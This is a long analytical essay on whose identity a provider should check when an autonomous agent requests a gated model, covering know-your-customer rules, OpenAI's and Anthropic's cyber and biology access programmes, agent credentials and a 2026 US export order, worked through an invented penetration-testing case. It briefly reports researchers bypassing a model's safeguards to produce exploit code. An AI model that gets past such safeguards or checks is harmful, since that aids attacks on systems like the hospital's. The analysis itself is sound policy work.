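# Whose identity counts when an autonomous agent requests a gated capability

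## What a gated capability is and who might be the one asking

A gated capability is an AI model or function that a provider opens only to those who meet a condition about who they are or what they will use it for. The provider is the company that runs the model and decides whether to grant access. A person or organisation that meets the condition is eligible. Most people who use AI models get them on the same terms, by opening an account, accepting some conditions and paying if they want more. During 2025 and 2026, AI companies and the US government began to restrict access to some models.

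Such conditions assume an identifiable requester. But the request often comes from an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and services without a person approving each step. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation, and it may start or hire other agents (subagents) for parts of the task. By the time a request reaches the provider, several people and companies may have been involved, and some of them may not be eligible.

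### What the gates hold back

OpenAI offers its GPT-5.6-Cyber model only through the upper tier of Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. The model specialises in finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break into systems. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% of requests for advanced techniques such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model it is built on, complied with 1.5%, or 2.0% with the looser safeguards of Daybreak's lower tier.

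The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures refusals more than skill. The general model did better than the specialised one under standard conditions on a benchmark of building a full exploit from a browser engine flaw, but the specialised model did better on another exploit benchmark. Much of the benefit to an approved customer is therefore that the model seldom refuses. OpenAI requires a further approval for the successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

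The biological counterpart is GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery, genomics and protein engineering. OpenAI worries that someone could use the same help for harmful biological work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a customer must be an organisation doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must also have its own controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users. Under the access rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription or joining a workspace does not by itself grant access.

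Access in both examples depends on verified identity and purpose. Other conditions concern nationality or location. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US order in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend two of its Claude models for all foreign nationals. Conditions can also concern ownership. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred companies subject to control from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place.

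These conditions apply to different kinds of entities, since only a human being has a nationality and only a company has shareholders. An agent has neither, so a provider that wants to apply either condition to an agent's request must first pick a person or company behind the agent.

### Know your customer

Providers took their way of checking customers from banks. A know-your-customer (KYC) check covers a customer's identity, and often their purpose and owners, before and during service. Banks use it to stop criminals from moving money under false names or through companies that hide them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's bureau against money laundering, set out four elements in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). A bank must identify the customer and verify that identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must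 do the same for its beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. It must understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to judge the customer's risk. It must also keep monitoring the customer, report suspicious transactions and, where the risk calls for it, update its information.

International standards also require a bank to identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and to verify that they have the authority to do so. This requirement is in *Recommendation 10*, in the text published by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), a regional body against money laundering. A treasurer who opens an account for her employer must therefore show who she is and that she may act for the company. The customer, owner and representative for one account can all be different, and the bank needs to know who each of them is.

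Identity checks appeal to AI companies because a request for an exploit can look the same whether a defender or a thief types it, so a filter that goes by content alone tends to block both or help both. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user as well as the model. It did not want to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves, and "strong KYC and identity verification" offered clear criteria that it could automate over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

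The idea is older than these programmes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people can hand authority to software, noted that researchers had already proposed KYC for companies that supply computing power. The idea has since spread quickly, and OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations in *Daybreak for frontline defenders*.

### When nobody is at the keyboard

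A login is a good moment for an identity check. When a person unlocks the account with a physical security key, types a request and reads the answer, the provider has fair grounds to think it is serving the same person it checked last month.

An agent can reach the same model without any of that. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company goes through a business check and waits for a decision. An administrator then switches on gated access for one project, after which "approved users or services" can send requests with the project's API key, a string of characters that a program attaches to each request. A service here is a program, and it can send requests with no person present. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also limits the network addresses from which the key will work, which narrows down the machine sending the request but doesn't help identify the person.

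The work can also continue after the facts that were checked have changed. When OpenAI launched the pilot of its access programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, it already described models that could work by themselves for hours or even days. Over a run of several weeks, an employee can resign, a visa can expire or an investor can sell its shares. The credential (the key or other token that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission) keeps working unless someone withdraws it.

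Several people may also be directing the agent. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of the standards for identifying agents, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identity. With a shared key, the provider receives the same credential no matter which colleague wrote the instruction.

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, authority passes from the user to the agent and then to the subagent. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the buttons that let an app read a user's calendar, handles a single grant from a user to an application well, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it has no means of carrying authority through several grants in a row.

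Agents differ from the overnight scripts that companies have run on shared passwords for decades. The author of a script wrote down each call it makes, but someone who gives an agent a goal may not know that, nine days later, the agent will use a gated model to reach it. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. South and colleagues think existing login and permission standards will be enough once engineers extend them with credentials for agents. Otsuka and colleagues think identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles, because agents lack the body and legal status to which a person's identity can attach.

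### A running case

The following case is invented. A security firm incorporated in Delaware tests other organisations' computer systems by trying to break into them, with their permission. Its shares divide as follows:

- Two US founders hold 45%, one of them 30% and the other 15%.
- A holding company in Singapore holds 40%.
- A company from a country that the provider bars holds the remaining 15% directly. The same company owns 60% of the Singapore holding company.

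A hospital hires a security firm to look for weaknesses in its network. The firm uses a gated cybersecurity model through an account held by its team lead, an American who has passed the provider's identity check. She starts an agent on a third company's coding platform, which passes the agent's requests to the model. A French engineer on her team, who lives in the United States on a work visa, gives the agent about half of its instructions. During its three-week run, the agent hires a second agent, which belongs to a contractor abroad, to analyse one part of the hospital's software. The hospital receives a report at the end.

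Suppose that on the sixteenth night the agent asks the gated model for a working exploit against the hospital's login server. Everyone at the firm is asleep. The agent is following up an instruction that the engineer gave a week earlier, and it is building on something that the contractor's agent found that afternoon. The parties with some claim to be the one asking are these:

| Candidate | In the running case | What speaks for it |
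|---|---|---|
| Account holder | The team lead | She passed the check, and the credentials are hers |
| Instructing person | The French engineer for this request, the team lead for others | The instruction sent the agent in this direction |
| Employer | The Delaware firm | It directs both employees and took on the hospital's contract |
| Owners | The founders, the Singapore holding company and the company from the barred country | They can influence the firm and share in its profits |
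| Platform | The coding platform | Its servers send the request and receive the answer |
| Recipient of the output | The hospital | It wanted the work and gets the report |
| The agent itself | The firm's agent, or the contractor's | It selected this request at this moment |

The company from the barred country may matter even if it has never heard of the hospital. Anthropic's ownership rule rests on the fear that a government could compel a company under its control to share data, which could happen whether or not the owner follows the company's daily work. The engineer may matter too, even though he has no account of his own. After the June 2026 order, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, a US firm, advised companies to find out whether foreign employees could reach the restricted models "directly or indirectly", and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* includes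 autonomous agents among the routes to examine.

The platform matters partly because it can hide context from the model's provider. OpenAI has warned that it may see less of the user, the surroundings and the purpose of a request when customers come through third-party platforms. The hospital never uses the model directly. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security companies that serve clients. It said in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that access to the models stays with the approved partner, while the customer gets the partner's help in finding and fixing weaknesses.

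Even "the agent itself" could mean any of three things that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, or the particular process running on a machine. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. If the platform restarts the firm's agent on a new server in the second week, a new process runs the same configuration.

### Four questions inside one check

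When a security researcher logs in to her own account to test her own server, she is the person who is authenticated, who is eligible, who benefits, and who is accountable for the result. A single identity check covers all four roles, so nobody has reason to distinguish them. In the running case, we have to ask separately who fills each role.

South and colleagues define authentication as confirming an entity's identity. On the sixteenth night, the provider can authenticate a credential and trace it to the team lead's account. But the provider cannot tell from the credential who wrote the instruction or which agent's finding prompted the request.

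A party is eligible if it meets the condition on the gate, so the provider must decide which party to test before it can apply the condition. Eligibility is easy to confuse with authorisation, which, as South and colleagues use the term, determines what an authenticated party may do. The team lead can authorise her colleague to use the agent, but if the gate requires American nationality, her permission does not make him eligible.

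Several parties benefit. The hospital learns about its own weaknesses, the firm gets a fee, the shareholders have a claim on any remaining profit, and the contractor may keep what its agent learned about the hospital's software. Bank regulators look mainly at the money. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* describes beneficial owners as the people who "own, control, and profit from companies". With a gated model, the knowledge may matter more, because a working exploit is useful to anyone who has a copy, whether or not they are a shareholder.

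The accountable party is the person or organisation that must answer, in contract or law, for what the agent did. If the exploit knocks out the login server and the wards lose their patient records for a night, the hospital will want someone to pay. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract law still applies, though, and the hospital has a contract with the firm. The provider's terms create separate duties, which may fall on a different party. OpenAI's Daybreak rules make "you" responsible for keeping use within the approved scope. That word is clear enough when one researcher uses one account, but much less clear when a team shares an agent.

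## The verified customer in current access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify customers before giving them access to their strongest cybersecurity models. Individuals can get the lowest tier of either company's programme, but only organisations can apply for the tiers that cover exploit writing. The verified customer behind a request for an exploit is therefore normally a company, and the provider may have seen the ID of only one person who works there.

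### How OpenAI checks a person

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and has since renamed it Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking a patch. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised attacks on systems. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although some may hold Red as an exception.

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and must secure the account before OpenAI checks their identity. To do this, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message, and register a physical security key. The key holds a passkey, a cryptographic secret that replaces the password. Persona, a company that specialises in identity checks, then verifies the applicant. The verification combines a government ID, KYC checks and signals such as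 the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

OpenAI accepts only hardware keys that prevent the passkey from being copied, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. During registration the key sends signed information about its model, and OpenAI currently rejects two TrustKey models. OpenAI made Advanced Account Security compulsory for individual members from June 1, 2026. Biometric Update reported that the hardware key requirement would start on September 1, but OpenAI later gave existing members until October 1.

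Biometric Update distinguishes the ID check, which connects a real person to the account, from the key, which protects that account at later logins. When a researcher logs in with her key two months after the ID check, OpenAI learns that someone has the device she registered, but it has to infer that this person is her.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical problem in its verification process and told the holders to apply again. Users who lose access because their account security lapsed, for example after they remove their only key, must also repeat the identity check.

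Most employees can't use this route because Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts that a company manages. The team lead in the running case could therefore get individual approval only on an account outside her employer's control.

### How OpenAI checks a company

Any employee can start a company's application, but OpenAI requires an administrator to approve and submit it. Persona then emails the contact on the form for a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable. The person who submits the form must also show a government ID, according to OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Romanian version of the application. Other employees may never show one, because OpenAI can verify an enterprise customer as an organisation instead of checking each user individually.

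After approval, the owner of the company's ChatGPT workspace chooses which of its users and groups get access, and an administrator does the same for API projects. For Red, OpenAI requires the company to enforce single sign-on, a central login that covers many services. OpenAI checks the make of an individual researcher's security key itself but lets a company attest that its login resists phishing, so it knows less about how the company's employees log in.

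### What the contract approves

OpenAI's enterprise contract, published under the programme's old name, uses the term "Approved Access Credentials" for the organisation ID, the API keys and the particular end-user IDs that OpenAI has approved for a permitted use. An organisation ID stands for a company, a user ID for one person's account and an API key for a project. The customer is responsible for whatever happens under any of these credentials.

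The customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. It may not share the credentials or the capabilities with third parties without OpenAI's written consent. The addendum containing these rules does not define "personnel". The French engineer surely qualifies, since he is an employee. The firm's agent is presumably a tool that the personnel use. The contractor abroad, whose agent joins partway through the job, is harder to classify.

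A customer also warrants that everything on its form is true, and it must tell OpenAI in writing about material changes. Failing to report them is a material breach of the contract. What the customer must report depends on the form, which asks about the organisation, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its intended use. The firm would have to report a new main contact, or a move from testing its own network to testing clients' networks. It probably wouldn't have to report that an engineer had joined or left the team, unless it had named that engineer on the form.

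OpenAI's current English form, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires applicants to be willing to supply more information both before and after they get access. OpenAI could use this requirement to ask who is on a team. OpenAI acknowledges in the form that it does not expect identity and use-case information to prevent all misuse, and it also relies on its other safeguards.

### Anthropic's grants

Anthropic also approves organisations, but at its higher tiers it limits the number of people. On October 6, 2026, it replaced a single level of access with the three tiers of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access covers exploit development and authorised penetration testing, which is the work the firm in the running case does. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic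 reviews those applications with the US government. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and their approval covers nobody else.

An owner or administrator submits one application for an organisation, and Anthropic issues a grant to the organisation as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an administrator then attaches the grant to a workspace (a section of the organisation's account) and adds the approved users. On Enterprise plans, the administrator assigns the grant to a role. Team plans can get only Defense Access, which applies to every user in the organisation.

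Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. Administrators count towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, Anthropic cuts off all the organisation's workspaces until it complies. At both tiers, the organisation may add only people from the team it named in its application, and it must attest that it runs background checks. A testing firm must also show professional standing in its own name, for instance through an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, among other evidence.

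Under these rules, Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to approving a particular team of people. But the seat limit counts workspace members, so a colleague who writes instructions for the team lead's agent but has no login does not take up a seat.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Retained requests could later help to establish who was directing an agent, but only if the agent had passed on a name or some other trace of that person. An agent that turns a week-old instruction into a new request may well leave this out.

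### ID documents and the privacy objection

Anthropic also checks identities outside its cyber programme. Since April 2026 it has asked some Claude users to verify themselves through Persona, either when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying a business needs the same, plus the company's legal name, address and registration number.

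Anthropic does not accept employee badges, so the documents it does accept show who the representative is but give little evidence that she works for the company. For the cyber programme, Anthropic partly addresses this by telling organisations to apply from an account on their own email domain, if they have one.

In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market research firm Forrester predicted that Anthropic would have to defend its privacy promises and would frustrate some of its users. Forrester thought that people who wanted a simple answer might object to showing an ID. They could move to a company that doesn't ask for one, or run a model on their own machines. Forrester also listed easier tracking of what users do as a benefit to Anthropic, though a privacy advocate would consider it a drawback.

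Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum it needs, uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. Persona holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not keep copies of the images. It does not share the data for marketing, but will hand it over in response to a valid legal demand.

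This addresses the worry about commercial reuse, but it does less for a researcher who fears a government request or a breach at Persona, which now checks customers for both companies. Forrester's prediction that users will leave seems stronger for people with everyday questions than for customers who need a gated model, because they can't get the same model elsewhere.

The provider also learns less from an identity check when an agent makes the requests, even though the customer gives up the same privacy. The team lead may hand over a passport and a selfie, and the provider still knows nothing about the engineer who instructs the agent. To identify the engineer through the same checks, the provider would have to collect documents from everyone who might instruct the agent.

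### A biology programme

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets similar terms for organisations that want to use the company's general-purpose models for legitimate biological work. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a tie to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission.

OpenAI then asks the customer to confirm that it has controls against its own insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access. The customer must have a named person overseeing access to the programme and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI thus expects someone at the customer to know who is using the models day to day, and does not commit to checking this itself.

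OpenAI sometimes approves a unit smaller than an institution for access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. At a US university without an enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory applies, and approval does not extend to other laboratories just because their members share an email domain. OpenAI also prohibits customers from giving outsiders access, including through agents. Anthropic is setting up a life-sciences programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants.

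### What an agent brings to the gate

These programmes permit automated use. In June 2026 OpenAI told customers that they could use trusted access in build pipelines, the chains of programs that test and package software whenever a developer changes it. OpenAI's current guide recommends versions of its coding agent, Codex, for approved automation. When someone signs in to Codex with an API key, OpenAI grants whatever access the key's project has.

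OpenAI tells companies to name the person who will run their first workflow, and a human reviewer, before they start it, which helps if something goes wrong. But for an API request under Daybreak, OpenAI tells them to supply the project's key, the model's name and the access tier, none of which identifies the person giving instructions.

Anthropic is moving its cyber customers away from API keys. Anthropic requires organisations to turn them off for Red Team and Specialized Access. Defense Access still allows keys that expire within seven days, but from December 15, 2026 it will not allow any. The replacement for automated jobs works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*:

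1. The company's own identity system gives the running job a signed token that describes the job.
2. The job sends this token to Anthropic, which verifies the signature and compares the description with a rule that the company has set.
3. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived token of its own. With it the job can act as a service account, a "named, non-human identity" with no email address or password.

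Anthropic's token lasts an hour by default, and the software exchanges it for a new one shortly before it expires. An agent that ran continuously for three weeks would use more than 500 tokens without anyone logging in. This improves security because a thief who copies a token can use it only briefly, and the company can more easily see which job did what. But the token does not identify who gave the job its instructions. Anthropic does not require that information, though a company could probably add it, because Anthropic lets the company write rules that demand exact values in the first token, and one of those values could be the name of the instructing person.

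The record can even show a person where a program was acting. OpenAI has a similar system, and in Codex it allows an automated job to act as a ChatGPT user as well as a service account. The credentials compare as follows:

| Credential | What the provider can tell | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware passkey | Which verified person's account it is, and that someone has the registered device | Whether that person is passing on a colleague's instructions |
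| Company single sign-on | Which user of the approved organisation logged in | Whether the provider has ever seen that user's ID, and who else directs the work |
| API key | Which organisation and project the request belongs to | Which person or program sent it |
| Federated token | Which service account the job is using | Who told the job what to do |

### The team lead and the engineer

On the sixteenth night, the firm's agent asks for a working exploit. Neither provider allows this under an individual approval, so the firm itself needs Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. In this example, it has one of them, along with the separate arrangement that both providers require for client work.

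If the team lead submitted the firm's application, the provider has seen her ID. If an administrator submitted it, the provider may know her only as a user the firm added.

OpenAI's contract is ambiguous about the engineer. He meets its requirement that people with access be the firm's personnel and have a valid need, but he has no account, so he is not on the list of user IDs that OpenAI approved. If the agent uses an API key, OpenAI may never check anyone against that list. If the agent runs under the team lead's login, OpenAI will record his instruction as hers. The firm could give him a login, and under the published steps he might not have to show an ID to get one.

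Anthropic's rules are clearer. If the engineer belongs to the team the firm named, an administrator can add him to the workspace, using one of the 75 seats. If nobody adds him and he instructs the agent anyway, the firm has let someone use the model without a seat, and Anthropic has no obvious way to detect this.

A provider could reply that it doesn't need to know about the French engineer, because it checked the firm, which chose its staff and accepted responsibility for what they do. That is reasonable when access depends on the firm's purpose and controls, and it spares hundreds of employees from showing their passports. It fails when access depends on the person. Under an order like the one of June 2026, which shut out foreign nationals, the engineer would be ineligible, but his requests would still arrive with the credentials of an approved American firm.

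## Nationality, residence and location

The June 2026 order went by nationality. A rule about location would have let the French engineer in, because he lives in the United States. Companies and governments use at least four tests of where a customer comes from, and it is easy to confuse them:

- Citizenship is a person's legal membership of a state. A passport usually proves it, and some people hold more than one.
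- Permanent residence is the right to live in a country indefinitely without being a citizen. In the United States, a green card proves it. The engineer's work visa is temporary and does not give him this status.
- Present location is where a person is when they use the service, which can change within a day.
- A company's country may mean the place of its incorporation or the place of its headquarters.

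The phrase "foreign national" hides some of these differences. Anthropic used it for the people the June order excluded, but the government's letter relied on a legal definition that leaves out permanent residents.

### The deemed-export rule

US export controls cover information as well as goods. If an American company emails a controlled chip design to Paris, it has exported the design. If someone at the company shows the same design to a French colleague in Boston, US law treats that as an export to France too, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rule, says in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that there is no more effective way to disclose technical know-how than to work side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

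To find out whether it needs a licence, a company has to answer five questions:

1. Does the rule cover the information? It applies to source code and to "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. It leaves out most published information, fundamental research and object code, the machine-readable form of a program.
2. Will the company release it? Showing or explaining something can be enough. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained in 2016 that a brief look is not necessarily a release, and that an unused opportunity to look is not one at all.
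3. Is the recipient a foreign person? US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not. Students, tourists and staff on work visas are. So are companies incorporated abroad.
4. Which country does the recipient count as? The answer is the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.
5. Would the company need a licence to send the same technology to that country? If not, it can go ahead.

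Under the third question, the Delaware firm in the running case is not a foreign person, whoever owns it.

The fourth question matters for people with ties to several countries. The bureau gives the example of an Indian citizen who obtains permanent residence in the United Kingdom. A company that releases technology to her is exporting to the United Kingdom, even if she is visiting Germany or the United States. If she becomes a British citizen and keeps her Indian passport, she still counts as British, because her British citizenship is more recent. In doubtful cases, the bureau looks at a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

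The State Department's rules for military technology are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under the State Department's rules counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where they have permanent residence. Someone who left a barred country and later became a British citizen is treated as British under the Commerce Department's rules, but still counts as a national of the barred country under the State Department's.

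The person's employer can matter as well. If a US company hires an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations, it needs a licence only for technology that would need one for export to India. But if the engineer is on sabbatical and still works for the listed organisation, the bureau treats anything released to him as released to his employer.

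### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

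Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not mention them.

More ID checks would not have solved this quickly. Anthropic accepts driver's licences as identification, but they don't normally show citizenship. A French passport shows citizenship, but not whether the holder also has a green card. To apply the order correctly, Anthropic would have needed immigration documents from a large number of its users.

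The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that this amounted to making a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had found only minor flaws. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

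More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. At those organisations, access now depended on the government's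 approval of the employer rather than on each employee's citizenship.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

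Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. None of the three commitments, as the letter states them, required Anthropic to find out its users' nationality. The government lifted its nationality restriction in return for better safeguards, which suggests that the restriction was a stopgap.

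### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but its breadth here as unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national anywhere.

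The letter cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. France is not one of those countries, so the second ground is a poor explanation for excluding the engineer.

A more basic problem is that a person who uses a hosted model never receives it. They send text to the provider's servers and get text back, while the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on those servers. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of controlled technology, but a control on weights would affect only those Anthropic employees who handle them and are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

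To reach ordinary users, Commerce has to argue that access to the running model is a release. Its past positions count against this. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

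Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with much effort.

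Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology. A working exploit might be information necessary to develop or use a cyber weapon, and the user does receive it. This theory seems stronger, but it doesn't justify the order as written. Most of what people got from Fable 5 had nothing to do with weapons, so Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disagreed about.

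Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls were withdrawn a week later, but that did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

### Applying the order to an agent

Greenberg Traurig warned that compliance involves much more than controlling logins. A company may also have to control autonomous agents, API calls, internal tools and any other system that passes prompts or code to a restricted model. The lawyers were also concerned about software that automatically switches to a provider's newest model. If the coding platform in the running case did this, the firm's agent could start using a restricted model that nobody at the firm had chosen. Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies find these connections to restricted models, reroute or disable them, and record when access stopped.

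If an order like the one in June covered the gated model in the running case, the firm would have to apply the order to the people who instruct the agent, see its output or maintain it, because the agent has no nationality.

The agent made the request on the sixteenth night, acting on an instruction the engineer had given a week earlier. If the government controls access to the model, the engineer has arguably used it through the agent. If the government controls the release of technology, he has done nothing wrong yet, because he is asleep and has received nothing.

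That changes in the morning if he opens the agent's log and reads the exploit. Export law fits this step best, because a foreign person in the United States has now received something that may be controlled technology. The provider can't observe this, and only the firm can prevent it, for instance by storing exploits where only US persons can open them. The hospital would need to take similar care if the final report contained the exploit and some of its staff were foreign nationals.

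Whoever maintains the agent can usually open its logs. Under the bureau's 2016 explanation, being able to read the logs is not itself a release. A cautious firm might still keep foreign staff away from maintenance, because it would struggle to prove later that they had not read the logs.

The case is simpler if the contractor's agent runs abroad, because sending it the exploit is then an export even without the deemed-export rule. The contractor may also be subject to a related rule on "deemed re-exports". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that a foreign firm that shares controlled US technology with an employee from a third country may need a licence, as if it were sending the technology to that country. Two agents could share a file with people of several nationalities in one afternoon without any person deciding to do so.

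### Anthropic's location rule

Anthropic's normal rules for Claude do not mention citizenship. Apart from the ownership rule, they require customers to be "physically located" in a country or region that Anthropic supports. A Chinese citizen in Boston meets the location condition, while an American visiting Shanghai does not, although she would pass every nationality test in US export law.

Location is also the only one of the four tests that could apply to an agent directly, because the agent runs on a machine with a physical location. But that location may have little to do with the people involved. If the platform restarts the firm's agent on a server in another country, the same people still direct it. If the engineer flies to Shanghai in the second week, the agent keeps working from his earlier instructions on a server in Virginia. He would break the rule by sending it a new instruction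 from Shanghai, but it is unclear whether he breaks it by letting the agent continue.

In the autumn of 2026, users began to report that Anthropic was closing accounts after checking their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a paying user, a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is a supported country. He said Anthropic blocked him immediately after he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a letter from Anthropic that cited "a large number of signals" of violations but did not identify them.

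Reports about Chinese passports followed in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a user who passed a check on October 31, faced a second on November 12 and then lost the account. Another user said that a Chinese passport had passed review but that Anthropic later revoked access. Other people with Chinese passports said they had passed and were still using Claude.

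These reports come from users, and most users don't know why a company closed their account. As of November 12, Anthropic had not published the total number of identity checks or account closures. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason for suspending Russian users.

Some people with Chinese passports passed verification while others were banned, which suggests that Anthropic is not simply banning Chinese citizens. Anthropic may have found that some users had opened their accounts from China, or used Claude there through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Its help page once listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. Anthropic may also treat a passport as one of several signs of where someone lives. Nationality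 would then have some influence on decisions under a rule that officially concerns only location, and a customer who had moved abroad could find it hard to prove that they no longer lived in China.

### The engineer with a visa and with a green card

The engineer's result depends on the test and, for two of the tests, on his immigration status:

| Test | On a work visa | With a green card |
|---|---|---|
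| US citizenship | Fails | Fails |
| The June order's "foreign person" definition | Excluded | Allowed |
| The ordinary deemed-export rule | Counts as French, so the firm needs a licence only if it would need one for France | The firm needs no licence |
| Present location in the United States | Passes | Passes |
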